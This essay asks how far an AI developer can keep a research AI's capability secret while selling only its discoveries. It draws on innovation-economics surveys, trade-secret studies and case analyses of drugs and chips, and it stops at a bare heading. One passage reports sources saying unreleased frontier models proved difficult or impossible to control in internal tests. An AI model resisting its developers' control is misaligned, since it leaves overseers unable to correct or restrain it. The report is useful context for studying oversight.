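# Process secrecy, product secrecy and what leaks when an AI is used only in-house

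## What does it mean to sell what an AI discovers but not the AI?

A company that owns an advanced AI system can charge customers to use it, as the large AI developers now do. Or it can keep the system for internal-only use, meaning that no one outside the company has access, and sell only what the system's research produces, such as a new drug or a better chip.

How long an owner could hold a lead in this way depends on what outsiders can learn from the things it sells. Economists of innovation have studied an older version of this problem, which they call appropriability, or how far an innovator can keep the profit from an innovation away from imitators. Their rule of thumb is that a firm can hide how it makes a product more easily than it can hide the product itself. That rule comes from factories and their goods, and it may not apply to an AI that makes discoveries.

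### Products, processes and what a buyer can see

A product innovation is a new or improved thing that a firm sells, so buyers can examine it. For example, *Users as Innovators*, by the patent scholar Katherine Strandburg (2008), lists the mountain bike among the things people invented for their own use, but once a shop sells mountain bikes, any buyer can measure the frame and count the teeth on the gears.

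A process innovation is a new or improved way of making something, which the firm uses on its own premises. JD Supra's *Invention is "on sale" even if it's a secret?* describes how the chemical company Celanese sold the sweetener Ace-K to buyers including Coca-Cola, while secretly using its process for making the sweetener in Europe. A customer with a laboratory could identify Ace-K but would find it harder to work out how Celanese made it, because the molecule is the same whichever process is used, apart from traces of impurity.

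Whether something counts as a product or a process depends on who holds it. A gene sequencer is a product to the company that builds and sells it, but part of a process to the laboratory that buys it. The laboratory's own customers never see the sequencer.

Secrecy depends less on whether an invention is called a product or a process than on what the thing sold reveals. Strandburg (2004), in *What Does the Public Get?*, an article on patents and research, called an invention self-disclosing if people can learn how it works by examining what the firm sells, and non-self-disclosing if they cannot, coining both terms. The mountain bike is self-disclosing, and the Ace-K process is at least a good candidate for the other group. Products tend to be self-disclosing and processes tend not to be, but there are exceptions. A firm can sell software in a form that hides the source code, and a machining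 process can leave revealing marks on the part. Economists have also surveyed firms about secrecy.

The distinction also affects whether a firm chooses a patent or trade secrecy. A trade secret is valuable information that the law protects for as long as its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, whereas a patent expires. But trade secret law does not prevent others from discovering the information independently or by lawful reverse engineering (buying the product and taking it apart). A firm that sells a self-disclosing invention will therefore want a patent, since trade secrecy is of little use to it, while a firm with a non-self-disclosing invention can choose either.

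### A process one step further back

An AI system that does research is a process in this sense, but it is one step further from the product than a factory is. A factory makes things to an existing design, whereas a research system finds the design. A new pill, for example, requires finding a molecule and working out how to manufacture it. The pill comes directly from the manufacturing and only indirectly from the search.

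An owner who sells an AI's discoveries but not the AI can lose three things. The first is the artifact, meaning any finished result that leaves the owner's hands, such as a molecule, chip, design or proof. The second is the method of making the artifact, and the third is the research capability, the ability to keep producing new artifacts. A competitor who copies a drug takes the profit on that drug, and one who learns the manufacturing route can make it as cheaply as the owner does. Losing the research capability is far more serious, because a competitor who acquires it can go after every drug the owner has not found yet.

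"Research capability" is a bundle, and its parts are quite different in kind:

- Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They sit in files, and whoever copies the files and has suitable hardware can run the model.
- Algorithmic insights are techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Some are small enough to pass on in a conversation.
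- Data includes the material on which the developer trained the model and, for scientific work, the results of experiments that nobody published.
- Compute is the stock of chips, with the electricity to run them. It cannot leak. A competitor has to buy it or rent it.
- Know-how is what the staff have learned about making the rest work together, much of it never written down.

A leak of one part doesn't necessarily give away the rest. Someone who steals the weights can use the model but may not be able to build its successor, and a rival who learns the central insight still needs the compute to use it.

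Ordinary research tools offer a partial precedent. Strandburg discusses tools ranging from genetically modified mice to microscopes and laboratory protocols, and cites empirical work showing that researchers made a large share of such tools for their own use. She calls people and firms that develop technology to use rather than sell "user innovators". Using the invention often benefits them enough that they need neither patents nor secrecy, and many reveal what they have made. An AI developer that keeps a research system in-house is also a user innovator, but it differs from her ideal case because much of the system's value to the developer may depend on nobody else having it. Strandburg allows for such mixed motives, and notes that some inventors want exclusive use of their inventions.

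### Four forms of sale

An owner can let more or less of the capability out of the building. From the most exposed form of sale to the least:

1. A buyer of the weights can examine the trained model itself, run it without limit and alter it, though the training data and code stay with the seller.
2. A buyer of query access can examine the model's answers to questions of the buyer's own choosing, but not the model.
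3. A buyer of written results, such as a proof or a chip design, can examine a finished text, with as much of the reasoning as the seller left in.
4. A buyer of physical artifacts can examine an object, by measuring it, analysing it or cutting it open, and gets no account of how anyone found it.

Exposure probably drops most when a company sells written results instead of query access, because the seller then chooses the questions. A customer with query access can ask a model many thousands of questions and use the answers for distillation, which means training another model on them so that it acquires some of the first model's abilities. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, claims that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained models on the outputs of OpenAI's models, and it withholds the full reasoning of some of its models so that competitors cannot train on that too. A seller of results decides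 what anyone else sees, as OpenAI did in October 2026 when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

The order is rough. An engineer may learn more from a chip on a laboratory bench than from a vague written summary of its design. Even a sale that discloses as little as possible can provide an existence proof, which is evidence that a thing can be done but reveals little or nothing about how. Once a drug for a supposedly untreatable disease is in pharmacies, every competitor knows that such a drug is possible.

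### How close anyone is to doing this

Madison Mills's November 2026 Axios report, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), described a debate at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere in AI research over whether to stop releasing future frontier models to the public and reserve them for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. According to Mills, OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models far more powerful than any they have put on sale. Some participants saw the option of keeping the most capable systems inside the companies and giving outsiders access through products for business, science, mathematics and other fields.

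Mills's account rests on more than two dozen unnamed sources. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic announced such a plan in its reply. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic's said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The sources also gave safety as the reason for holding models back, saying that the models had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Mills does not describe anyone as wanting to keep a method from competitors. The motive makes little difference to what leaks, since competitors have no more access to a model held back for safety than to one held back for profit.

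It is less clear what the "products" would be. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, a summary of the Axios report, describes limited access through enterprise, scientific and mathematical applications. If a customer can type a question into such an application and the hidden model answers it, the company is still selling query access, though in a more limited form. It has moved to selling results only if it chooses the problems and hands over finished answers.

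Anthropic has taken some steps towards selling results in medicine. In June 2026 it announced that it would start its own drug programmes, limited to preclinical work (the stage before tests in humans) in areas that drug companies find financially unattractive. In a Reuters interview that Business Standard carried that September, its head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, confirmed that the company had built a laboratory for physical experiments, though a spokesperson said it was not specifically for drug discovery. Anthropic gave an update in October. Qazinform's *Anthropic reports early progress in using Claude to accelerate drug development* lists six partner organisations, Anthropic's own discovery programmes, and the purchase of Mithril Medicine, which is working on two rare forms of muscular dystrophy. Mithril has promising results in mice, and Anthropic expects that one of Mithril's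 candidates could enter human trials in late 2028 at the earliest. Nearly all of the work in the update is preclinical. The Tribune's *Anthropic uses Claude to generate 35,000 antibody designs for food allergy treatment* quotes the company as saying, "We plan to scale this work up substantially from here."

A partner's project in the same update suggests how little of a search would reach a customer. At Divergence Labs, Claude produced about 35,000 antibody designs in roughly a month for a possible food-allergy treatment. Early tests found 3 designs that could bind to the target molecule and 20 that could dislodge it from immune cells. Three of those 20 appeared to dislodge it better than a standard medication. The laboratory still has to combine the two functions in one drug. If it succeeds, a pharmacist will be able to buy that drug, but the laboratory can keep private the tens of thousands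 of failed designs and whatever the people running the search learned from them.

Anthropic is not a case of internal-only use, because it also sells access to its models, including to drugmakers. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* carries endorsements from executives at Bristol Myers Squibb and Genentech. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic's Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*, the company says it works on real drug programmes because that is the best way to find the bottlenecks in drug development. That sounds more like improving a tool it means to keep selling than preparing to withdraw it. But developing drugs does conflict with selling models to drugmakers. Two people familiar with the work told Reuters that customers may worry that Anthropic will learn from their competing drug programmes, even though it walls off their data. Kauderer-Abrams said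 the company is not running clinical trials for now, partly because of such concerns.

### Why an owner might stop selling access

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) describe the commercial case for going further in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it, and they expect two incentives to push companies towards it.

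One reason to keep an AI in-house is the labour it could provide. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, and a system that could do their job would let the company go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. Stix and colleagues think licensing revenue may come to look small compared with what a system's owner could gain by using it internally.

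The other incentive is rivalry. Training a leading model costs far more than answering a query (estimates are $40 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and a few cents per query), and a market with such costs can end up dominated by one company. A company that expects the first developer of human-level AI to take most of the gains has reason to keep competitors from using its best system, or even learning how good it is. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, similarly argues that a developer that sells its research tools speeds up its competitors' research as well as its own.

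If a query costs a few cents to answer, however, selling queries is a very good business, and an owner that stops gives up that income. The case for stopping depends on the system being worth more as a researcher than as a product, which in 2025 had been forecast but not observed. An owner that accepted the forecast would still need income in the meantime, and could earn some by selling discoveries without giving customers access to the system.

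Stix and colleagues acknowledge that there is little public evidence of a move towards internal-only use. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. These are delays before a release, and companies have ordinary reasons for them, such as safety testing. The examples of tools that stayed in-house are narrower. Meta used TestGen-LLM only on its own Instagram and Facebook platforms, and Google's engineers have an internal coding assistant trained on the company's proprietary data. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up, comes closest to declaring a policy of internal-only use. It says its one product will be a safe superintelligence, and Stix and colleagues infer that everything it builds before then will probably stay in-house.

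No company today has a research AI far ahead of all others and makes its money by selling the AI's discoveries rather than access to it. Several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Alphabet, compete, which limits what we can learn from present cases. When one developer matches another's result within a few months, outsiders can seldom tell whether something leaked or the second developer reached the result independently. A developer that withholds access can also lose customers to its competitors. A sole owner with a long lead would face less of this pressure, but its secrets would not necessarily be safer. Fewer outsiders would have the skill and compute to use a hint, but those who did would have much stronger reasons to buy every product and take it apart.

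## Are processes really easier to keep secret than products?

The best-known evidence that firms can hide a process more easily than a product comes from a questionnaire that Yale economists sent to American research managers in 1983. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) reports answers from 650 senior research and development (R&D) executives in 130 lines of manufacturing business. The executives rated several ways of protecting the competitive advantage from a new or improved process, and separately from a new or improved product, on a scale from 1 ("not at all effective") to 7 ("very effective"). They answered for their industry as a whole, so nobody had to reveal their own firm's practices.

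Executives gave secrecy an average score of 4.31 for processes and 3.57 for products, a gap more than ten times the standard error of either average. They rated patents lower for processes (3.52) than for products (4.33). Even for processes, they rated secrecy below lead time, the head start a firm gets by being first, which scored 5.11 for processes and 5.41 for products.

Levin and colleagues think secrecy about processes is both easier to maintain and more desirable than secrecy about products. Outsiders rarely see a process, and a firm has little reason to show it to them. To make money from a product, however, a firm has to advertise it and get it to customers, which exposes the technology inside. Product secrecy therefore scores low partly because it is hard to maintain and partly because firms don't want it.

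There were many exceptions. When Levin and colleagues grouped industries with similar answers, process secrecy averaged only 2.8 in one group of 38, well below the overall score for product secrecy. It averaged 4.6 or 4.7 in the other 92 industries. The scale is also subjective, so one executive's 5 may be another's 3. This matters less for the gap between process and product scores, because the same people rated both and generous raters presumably scored both higher.

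### A later survey finds no gap

Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, report a second survey, the 1994 Carnegie Mellon survey. They sent it to 3,240 R&D laboratories of American manufacturers and got 1,478 replies. They asked managers to estimate the percentage of their firm's innovations for which each form of protection had been effective over the previous three years, rather than to give a rating. Managers ticked one of five ranges, and Cohen and colleagues averaged the midpoints. After dropping the smallest firms, they had answers on secrecy from about 1,100 laboratories.

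Secrecy was effective for 51.0% of product innovations and 50.6% of process innovations. The table compares the two surveys on the forms of protection that both covered.

| Form of protection | Levin and colleagues, processes (1–7) | Levin and colleagues, products (1–7) | Cohen and colleagues, processes | Cohen and colleagues, products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 4.31 | 3.57 | 50.6% | 51.0% |
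| Patents (to prevent copying) | 3.52 | 4.33 | 23.3% | 34.8% |
| Lead time | 5.11 | 5.41 | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Sales and service | 4.55 | 5.59 | 30.7% | 42.7% |

If we take the 1994 figures at face value, secrecy protected new products about as often as new processes. The standard claim that processes are easier to keep secret is then wrong in its simplest form, and the owner of an AI system could not assume it will stay hidden just because it counts as a process.

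Cohen and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. They say firms put relatively more emphasis on secrecy for processes, and give the usual explanation, that the public sees less of them. They are ranking secrecy against other kinds of protection. Patents, lead time and sales efforts all protected a smaller share of processes than of products, while secrecy protected about the same share of both. Secrecy therefore ranked clearly first for processes, but tied with lead time for products. They acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy's own score did not change. So firms do rely on secrecy more than anything else to protect a new process, but perhaps only because the alternatives are less effective for processes.

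Cohen and colleagues compared rankings from the 1983 and 1994 surveys because the scores used different scales. They included only large firms and the 33 industries they could define identically in both surveys. In 1983, secrecy did not rank first or second for protecting products in any of these industries, and it ranked last in 22. By 1994, it ranked first or second in 24. For processes, the number of industries where secrecy ranked first or second rose from 12 to 31, narrowing the gap between the two.

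Cohen and colleagues say they do not know why. They have some evidence against the most obvious explanation, a change in the wording of the question. In 1995 the US National Science Foundation ran a pilot survey of 236 firms with a rating scale much like Yale's. For products, the firms rated secrecy just behind lead time and well ahead of patents. Japanese managers who answered the Carnegie Mellon questions rated secrecy the least effective of the major forms of protection, so the wording does not seem to bias answers in favour of secrecy.

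A bigger problem is that managers may say secrecy protected a product when it did so only until launch. Cohen and colleagues note that firms typically want to keep most inventions secret at some point in their development. They assume that managers counted only the cases where secrecy played a significant role, but secrecy can play a significant role and still end at launch. A carmaker that hides next year's model until it reaches the showroom may truthfully report that secrecy protected its advantage, even though any rival can then buy the car and dismantle it. Firms also split inventions up. For example, chemical companies sometimes patent some elements of an innovation and keep others secret. The 51% figure for products is therefore compatible with buyers learning a great deal from what they buy.

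It may be wrong to take the percentages literally. Johnson, Cohen and Junker (1999), in *Measuring Appropriability in Research and Development with Item Response Models*, compared them with answers to another question in the same survey, which asked for what share of innovations the firm had applied for a patent. Patents can't protect a larger share of innovations than the firm tried to patent, yet many laboratories' answers implied that they did. Some managers may have ignored the percentages and ticked a box on a scale from low to high. Others may have counted only the innovations where they had used patents to protect their advantage. If they read the secrecy question the same way, then 51% means that secrecy worked in about half of the cases where a firm relied on it, and doesn't show how often firms rely on it. When Johnson and colleagues dropped the percentages and treated the answers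 as five ordered grades, secrecy still appeared to work equally well for products and processes.

The 1994 survey is better evidence of how firms protect their profits than of what outsiders can learn by buying a product. The Yale survey has the same limitation, though its result agrees with the rule.

### Chemicals and machines differ

The equal averages of 1994 hide gaps in opposite directions. These are the shares of innovations for which secrecy was effective in some of the industries that Cohen and colleagues surveyed:

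| Industry | Processes | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 68.1% | 53.6% |
| Basic chemicals | 58.4% | 48.0% |
| Plastic resins | 63.0% | 55.9% |
| Electronic components | 46.5% | 34.0% |
| Semiconductors | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Computers | 42.5% | 44.2% |
| Communications equipment | 35.3% | 47.2% |
| General-purpose machinery | 37.5% | 49.2% |
| Machine tools | 48.0% | 61.5% |

Cohen and colleagues also divide industries by whether a typical product contains few separately patentable elements ("discrete" products such as drugs, chemicals and metals) or many ("complex" products such as computers, machinery and cars). Secrecy protected a larger share of processes than of products in 12 of the 17 discrete-product industries, but a smaller share in 14 of the 16 complex-product industries. Many of the individual differences are too small to mean much, and some industries had fewer than ten laboratories,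 but the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

For chemicals, the explanation is probably the one that the Ace-K sweetener illustrated. Machinery is harder to explain. The workings of a complicated machine may be harder to discover than those of a molecule, while competitors can buy the same equipment used to assemble it. Or machinery firms may have fewer processes worth protecting, since most other forms of protection also scored lower for their processes.

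Drug companies also behave as though processes are easier to hide. Cohen and colleagues found that drug laboratories, weighted by research budget, had applied for patents on about 96% of their product innovations but only 42% of their process innovations. Across all industries the figures were 49% and 31%. Asked about the most recent invention they had chosen not to patent, 24% of managers said their main reason was the information they would have to disclose. One chemical executive wondered whether a patent would "teach our competitors and give the shop away".

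### What inventors do when the law protects secrets better

Managers' opinions are a particularly unreliable guide to secrets. Searle (2021), in *The economic and innovation impacts of trade secrets*, a review for the UK's Intellectual Property Office, notes that firms are reluctant to report their strategy on trade secrets, or even that they have any. She considers the empirical evidence weak overall. Secrecy is popular in the surveys she cites. One found that 70% of British firms with product and process innovations used trade secrets to protect them, and she counts Anthony Arundel's 2001 study of European firms among those in which firms preferred secrecy to patents. These findings don't show that processes are easier to hide than products. Searle does say that firms favour trade secrets for processes, but some of her reasons concern patents. The patent system does not cover every process,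 and a patent holder has trouble noticing when a competitor uses a patented process in private.

Ganglmair and Reimers's *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation* (2019, revised 2024) looks at what inventors do instead of what managers say. It studies patents because secrets can't be observed. Trade secret law permits reverse engineering, so strengthening it helps inventors more when their inventions are hard to see in the product. If processes are less visible than products, process patents should therefore fall more than product patents when a state strengthens its trade secret law.

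In 1979 a national body of state law commissioners published a model law, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. Every American state except New York and North Carolina adopted it, at different times between 1981 and 2018. The effect varied with the law a state already had. Virginia, for example, stopped requiring holders to use a secret or intend to use it, and raised its multiplier for punitive damages from 0.5 to 2. In Arkansas and Pennsylvania the new law was weaker than the old one. To measure these changes, Ganglmair and Reimers use an index by the economist Ivan Png, which scores each state's protection from 0 to 1 for every year from 1976 to 2008. Adoption raised a state's score by 0.42 on average.

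Ganglmair and Reimers matched the index to 1.45 million patents whose American inventors and owners all came from a single state. They sorted the patents by the wording of their claims, the numbered statements that set out what a patent covers. A process claim lists steps, such as those for making a compound, whereas a product claim describes a thing. Some claims define a product by how it is made. They counted a patent as a process patent if at least one of its independent claims (those that stand on their own) described a process or defined a product in this way. By this rule, 47% of the patents were process patents, and the rest were product patents. They left out patents on business methods, following Strandburg's argument that such methods are self-disclosing even though they are processes.

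Their main calculation compares patenting within each technology class:

ln(patents) = β × protection + class-and-state effect + class-and-year effect + error

Each observation covers one technology class in one state in one year. The class-and-state effect controls for lasting local specialities, such as a state's consistently high number of oil patents. The class-and-year effect controls for national booms and slumps in a technology. β then shows whether patenting in a class fell in the states that strengthened their law, compared with the same class in other states at the same time. Ganglmair and Reimers estimated β separately for process and product patents.

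Going from the bottom of the index to the top would cut process patents by 11.9% and product patents by 1.4%, though the product figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The average change in a state's law would cut them by about 5.0% and 0.6%, respectively. So when secrecy becomes safer, inventors seem to patent fewer processes but about as many products.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. A different statistical model, better suited to small counts, implies falls of roughly 23% for process patents and 8% for product patents over the full range of the index. When Ganglmair and Reimers look at individual patents instead of totals, the effect is modest. An average change in the law lowers the chance that a patent includes a process by about 1.5%, from a base of 42 in 100. The effect shrinks by more than half when they classify a patent by its first claim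 alone. But they find no effect when they test false dates for each state's change in the law, one to four years before the real one, which suggests that process patenting was not already falling.

Ganglmair and Reimers's results by technology match the industry pattern in the 1994 survey. The shift away from process patents is clear in discrete technologies, including chemicals and pharmaceuticals. In complex ones, such as telecommunications and semiconductors, it is small enough to be due to chance. They had expected this, because firms with complex technologies tend to combine patents and secrecy, while those with discrete ones tend to pick one or the other. Their explanation concerns how firms use the law, not what buyers can see, so the agreement with the survey may be partly a coincidence. Still, the signs of process secrecy are strongest in drugs and chemicals under both methods, which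 are quite different.

None of this shows that the processes stayed secret. An inventor might choose not to patent a process because rivals can't discover it, or because the patent would be too hard to enforce. Both reasons arise because the process is hidden from view, but only the first is evidence that competitors don't learn it.

### What secrecy costs later inventors

A patent tells other inventors how something works, so when inventors stop patenting processes, others may lose the chance to improve on them. Ganglmair and Reimers could not measure this loss, so they simulated it. In their model, an inventor decides whether a project is worth its cost, and then whether to patent the result or keep it secret. Someone else may later build on the invention if they can get access to it.

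In the model, a patented invention has a two-in-three chance of being accessible to others. Publication helps, but the patent holder can still stop people from using what they have read. The chance for a secret invention depends on its visibility, which the model draws at random from between 0 and 0.75 for a process and between 0.25 and 1 for a product. The average chance is therefore 37.5% for a secret process and 62.5% for a secret product. Patenting the average process nearly doubles the chance that someone can build on it, while patenting the average product raises it only slightly.

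Stronger protection for secrets makes some projects worth funding that otherwise would not be, and later inventors can build on a few of those even though they are secret. It also leads inventors to hide things they would otherwise have patented. Both effects are larger for processes, and in the simulations stronger protection harms follow-on innovation from processes more than from products. For society as a whole, some protection turns out to be better than none, but too much is harmful, and the best level is higher when research is expensive.

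The simulation helps show how the parts of the model interact, but it can't support the claim that processes are easier to hide, because Ganglmair and Reimers assumed that when they chose the ranges for visibility. They call it an open question whether better protection leads to enough new inventions to make up for the ones it hides.

### From production to research

In all these studies, a process is mainly a way of manufacturing something. Nobody asked the managers how well they could hide the methods their laboratories used to make discoveries. An AI that searches for drugs is such a method, so we have to infer how well it can be hidden from evidence that is mainly about manufacturing.

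The basic reason for expecting secrecy does apply to in-house AI, since customers don't visit computer clusters any more than they visit chemical plants. The point Levin and colleagues made about desirability applies too. A company that sells access to an AI has to show customers what the AI can do, but a company that uses its AI in-house and sells only drugs just has to show them the drugs.

The numbers apply less well to AI. The drug industry's 68% is about manufacturing drugs, so it can't be applied to an AI company just because the company sells drugs. The industries closest to AI development in the 1994 survey are computers and communications equipment, where secrecy worked no better for processes than for products. The patent evidence on software is also thin. Two-thirds of software patents in Ganglmair and Reimers' data include a process claim, largely because of how lawyers describe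 software. Leaving software patents out hardly changes their overall result, so we can learn little about software from it.

The two surveys also did not measure how long secrets last. Cohen and colleagues asked whether secrecy had protected an advantage during the past three years. Three years may be long enough for a small improvement to a production line, since the firm will have replaced it by then. But someone deciding whether to keep a research AI in-house needs to know whether the secret will last one year or ten.

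Another difficulty, which Cohen and colleagues point out, is that their percentages count every innovation equally, although a firm may earn 90% of the value from a tenth of its innovations. Most of the processes that managers had in mind were probably of modest interest to competitors, and many must have stayed secret because nobody tried hard to uncover them. A research AI far ahead of its rivals would be worth more than any of those processes, so competitors would spend more to learn how it works. The surveys' success rates for secrecy are therefore more likely to be too high than too low for such an AI, at least where the secret depends on rivals' lack of effort rather than on a lack of clues in the product.

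## What does a drug, a chip or a design reveal about the system that found it?

A competitor who takes a product apart may hope to learn what it is, how its maker produces it, or how its maker found it. Learning one of these doesn't give access to the next. The owner of a research AI cares most about hiding how the AI found the product.

### Four products taken apart

Rentosertib is Insilico Medicine's candidate drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. It is a small molecule, like most drugs that come as pills. A chemist with a sample could work out its structure using instruments that most university chemistry departments own, and could discover that it blocks an enzyme called TNIK by testing it against many proteins. The chemist could also draw up several plausible ways of making it, but wouldn't know which one Insilico uses, or at what temperatures and in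 which solvents.

The sample would not show how Insilico found the molecule, because a ten-year search by hand could have produced the same one. Outsiders know the method only because of what has been published. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, Insilico's software picked TNIK as a target by analysing data from patients' tissue. It then designed molecules with a generative adversarial network (two neural networks trained against each other, one producing candidates and the other judging them) and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. The work took about 18 months from choosing the target to refining the molecule, compared with the usual four to five years.

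The drug does reveal one thing the search found, its target, which can be valuable. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs* reports that Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, thinks the biggest challenge is still working out whether a target is biologically the right one for a disease. Someone who analyses a successful drug learns the right target for one disease, but not how to find targets for others.

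A biologic drug is a large molecule, usually a protein such as an antibody, that living cells produce. A laboratory can read the protein's chain of amino acids. But the cells also attach sugars to the protein, and the pattern of sugars can change how the drug behaves. That pattern depends on the type of cell and how the manufacturer grows it. A competitor can measure the sugars but can't work back from them to the cells, nutrients and temperatures, so it has to develop its own process and show that the result is similar enough. Production is therefore harder to infer than for a small molecule, as it also is for Premarin, a hormone drug extracted from mares' urine. The search for the protein is just as hidden as the search for a small molecule.

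A specialist laboratory can strip away a chip's layers one at a time, photograph each under an electron microscope and reconstruct the layout, though this is expensive for a modern chip. The images reveal much less about the manufacturing process, which involves hundreds of steps. They also don't show whether an AI helped design the layout. An AI may have done the macro placement, the stage that positions large blocks such as memories and affects how well the chip performs. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) explains that Google's AlphaChip divides the chip's surface into a grid and places one macro at a time. The finished chip shows where each macro ended up, but not the order in which AlphaChip placed them or the arrangements it tried in training.

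Software usually reaches customers as an executable file, which a computer can run but people can't easily read. Anyone can see what the program does by using it, and an expert can work out much of how it does it. The source code is harder to recover, because converting it into an executable discards the programmers' comments and often the names they chose. But a competitor may not need the source code. Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, point out that someone can correctly infer a program's behaviour without recovering its original names or source code. If an AI devised the algorithm inside the program, a competitor can copy the algorithm without learning anything about the AI.

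### Many searches can reach the same result

The discovery method is hard to infer because many different methods can arrive at the same product. Statisticians would express this as a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under two explanations:

likelihood ratio = P(product | method A) / P(product | method B)

Suppose a competitor wonders whether a new drug came from a neural network or from an older kind of search that breeds and mutates candidate molecules. If each method had about a one in a thousand chance of finding this particular molecule, seeing the drug should not change the competitor's estimate of which was used. If the neural network was 1.5 times as likely to find it, a competitor who started out 50% confident that a neural network was used should move only to 60%.

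We have good reason to expect ratios near one. A drug on sale binds to its target, is reasonably safe, lasts long enough in the body and is affordable to make, whatever method proposed it. Every search aims at these properties, and tests remove candidates that lack them, probably along with much of what is peculiar to any one method.

When researchers compare drug design methods, they rely on a molecule getting the same score whoever or whatever designed it. *Individual and collective human intelligence in drug design* compared human designers with genetic algorithms, a neural network and a tree search on tasks that score each molecule by its features.

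In chip design, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the Google paper behind AlphaChip, compared the AI with simulated annealing, a program called RePlAce, and a team of engineers who refined their layout over several weeks. Simulated annealing makes random changes and, over time, accepts fewer and fewer of those that make the layout worse. It used the same mathematical objective as the AI. RePlAce treats the layout as a system of electric charges. In the comparison with RePlAce, the researchers fixed each method's macros in place and used the same commercial software to improve the positions of the smaller components. A competitor looking at a chip finished this way would see the results of the AI's search mixed with those of the commercial software.

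*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) adds a commercial program from Cadence and three versions of AlphaChip: one trained from scratch, one that started from Google's published weights and one that started from the researchers' own. So a competitor that recognised AlphaChip's work would still have to tell one set of weights from another to learn about the most valuable part of the system.

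The ratio won't always be close to one. Some products may be so strange that only one kind of search would plausibly have found them. Small differences also compound. If each product were 10% more likely under the right method than under a rival, a hundred independent products would favour the right method by a factor of almost 14,000. An owner with a long catalogue is therefore more exposed than an owner with one drug. But to do this calculation, a competitor must already have thought of the right method and know it well enough to work out how often it would produce each product, and a competitor that knows this much hardly needs the evidence.

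### What a track record does reveal

Products reveal much more about how good a system is. Suppose that drug programmes normally succeed 10% of the time, and that a firm succeeds in 6 of its first 10. We can compare two explanations, that the firm's true success rate is 50% or that it is the usual 10%:

(0.5⁶ × 0.5⁴) / (0.1⁶ × 0.9⁴) ≈ 1,500

The record is about 1,500 times more likely under the higher rate. If these are the only two possibilities, a competitor who first gave the firm a 1% chance of having such a system should now give it about 94%.

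Suppose the competitor has two theories about how the system works, and both imply a 50% success rate. The ratio is then one, so competitors learn that the firm has a remarkable system, but not how it works.

They may also have to wait a long time to learn even that. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, a review, puts the median length of clinical development at 8.3 years and the approval rate for drugs entering Phase I trials (the first tests in humans) at about 7.9%. Smaller improvements in the success rate take far more data to detect. Narasimhan thinks the rate could double from 8% to 16%, which he regards as a huge gain for the industry. A firm with a true success rate of 50% would need about six programmes on average to build up 20-to-1 evidence against a rate of 10%, while a firm with a true rate of 16% would need nearly 90 to build up the same evidence against 8%.

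Competitors can get earlier clues from individual stages of testing. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* describes an analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues of AI-discovered drugs from companies built around AI. In Phase I, 21 of 24 succeeded, and in Phase II, 4 of 10 did, which is about normal for that phase. Another review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, attributes the difference to what each phase tests. Phase I mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and how the body handles it, while Phase II tests whether hitting the target helps patients. On this reading, the AI systems were good at designing molecules that the body tolerates and handles well, but no better than anyone else at choosing targets. Competitors can thus learn more from the success rates at each phase than from a single overall rate, because the separate rates can show which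 part of a research system is strong.

But a good record can also come from choosing easy projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives historical Phase I success rates of 40–65%. A result of 21 successes in 24 is about 23 times more likely if the true rate is 87.5% than if it is 65%. The same review cites an objection from Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Outsiders have to guess how hard the projects were, though the firm knows. The samples are also small and not random.

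Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind, has provided close to a real test of how much outsiders can learn from results alone. In February 2026 it announced IsoDDE, a drug-design system, and published a 27-page report on the system's performance without explaining how it works. The company uses IsoDDE daily in its own drug research, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI drug discovery spinoff Isomorphic Labs claims major leap*. It also has versions of the system for work with partners.

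In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, Mohammed AlQuraishi, who is building open versions of DeepMind's protein models, called Isomorphic's IsoDDE a major advance but said that "we know nothing of the details." IsoDDE made good predictions for molecules very unlike its training data, which suggested to him that Isomorphic had done "something pretty novel". Outsiders could not agree on what mattered most. Diego del Alamo, of Takeda Pharmaceuticals, noted that Isomorphic had tried to get private data from drug companies, and that nobody outside knew how much such data had helped. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed a rival open model, doubted that private data was essential, because his own team was improving without it. Isomorphic's president would say only that the advance came from a combination of compute, data and algorithms.

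These outsiders had more information than a customer would, because Isomorphic chose to publish scores on a range of technical tests. A company that sold only finished drugs would not have to publish such scores.

### Products that carry traces of their origin

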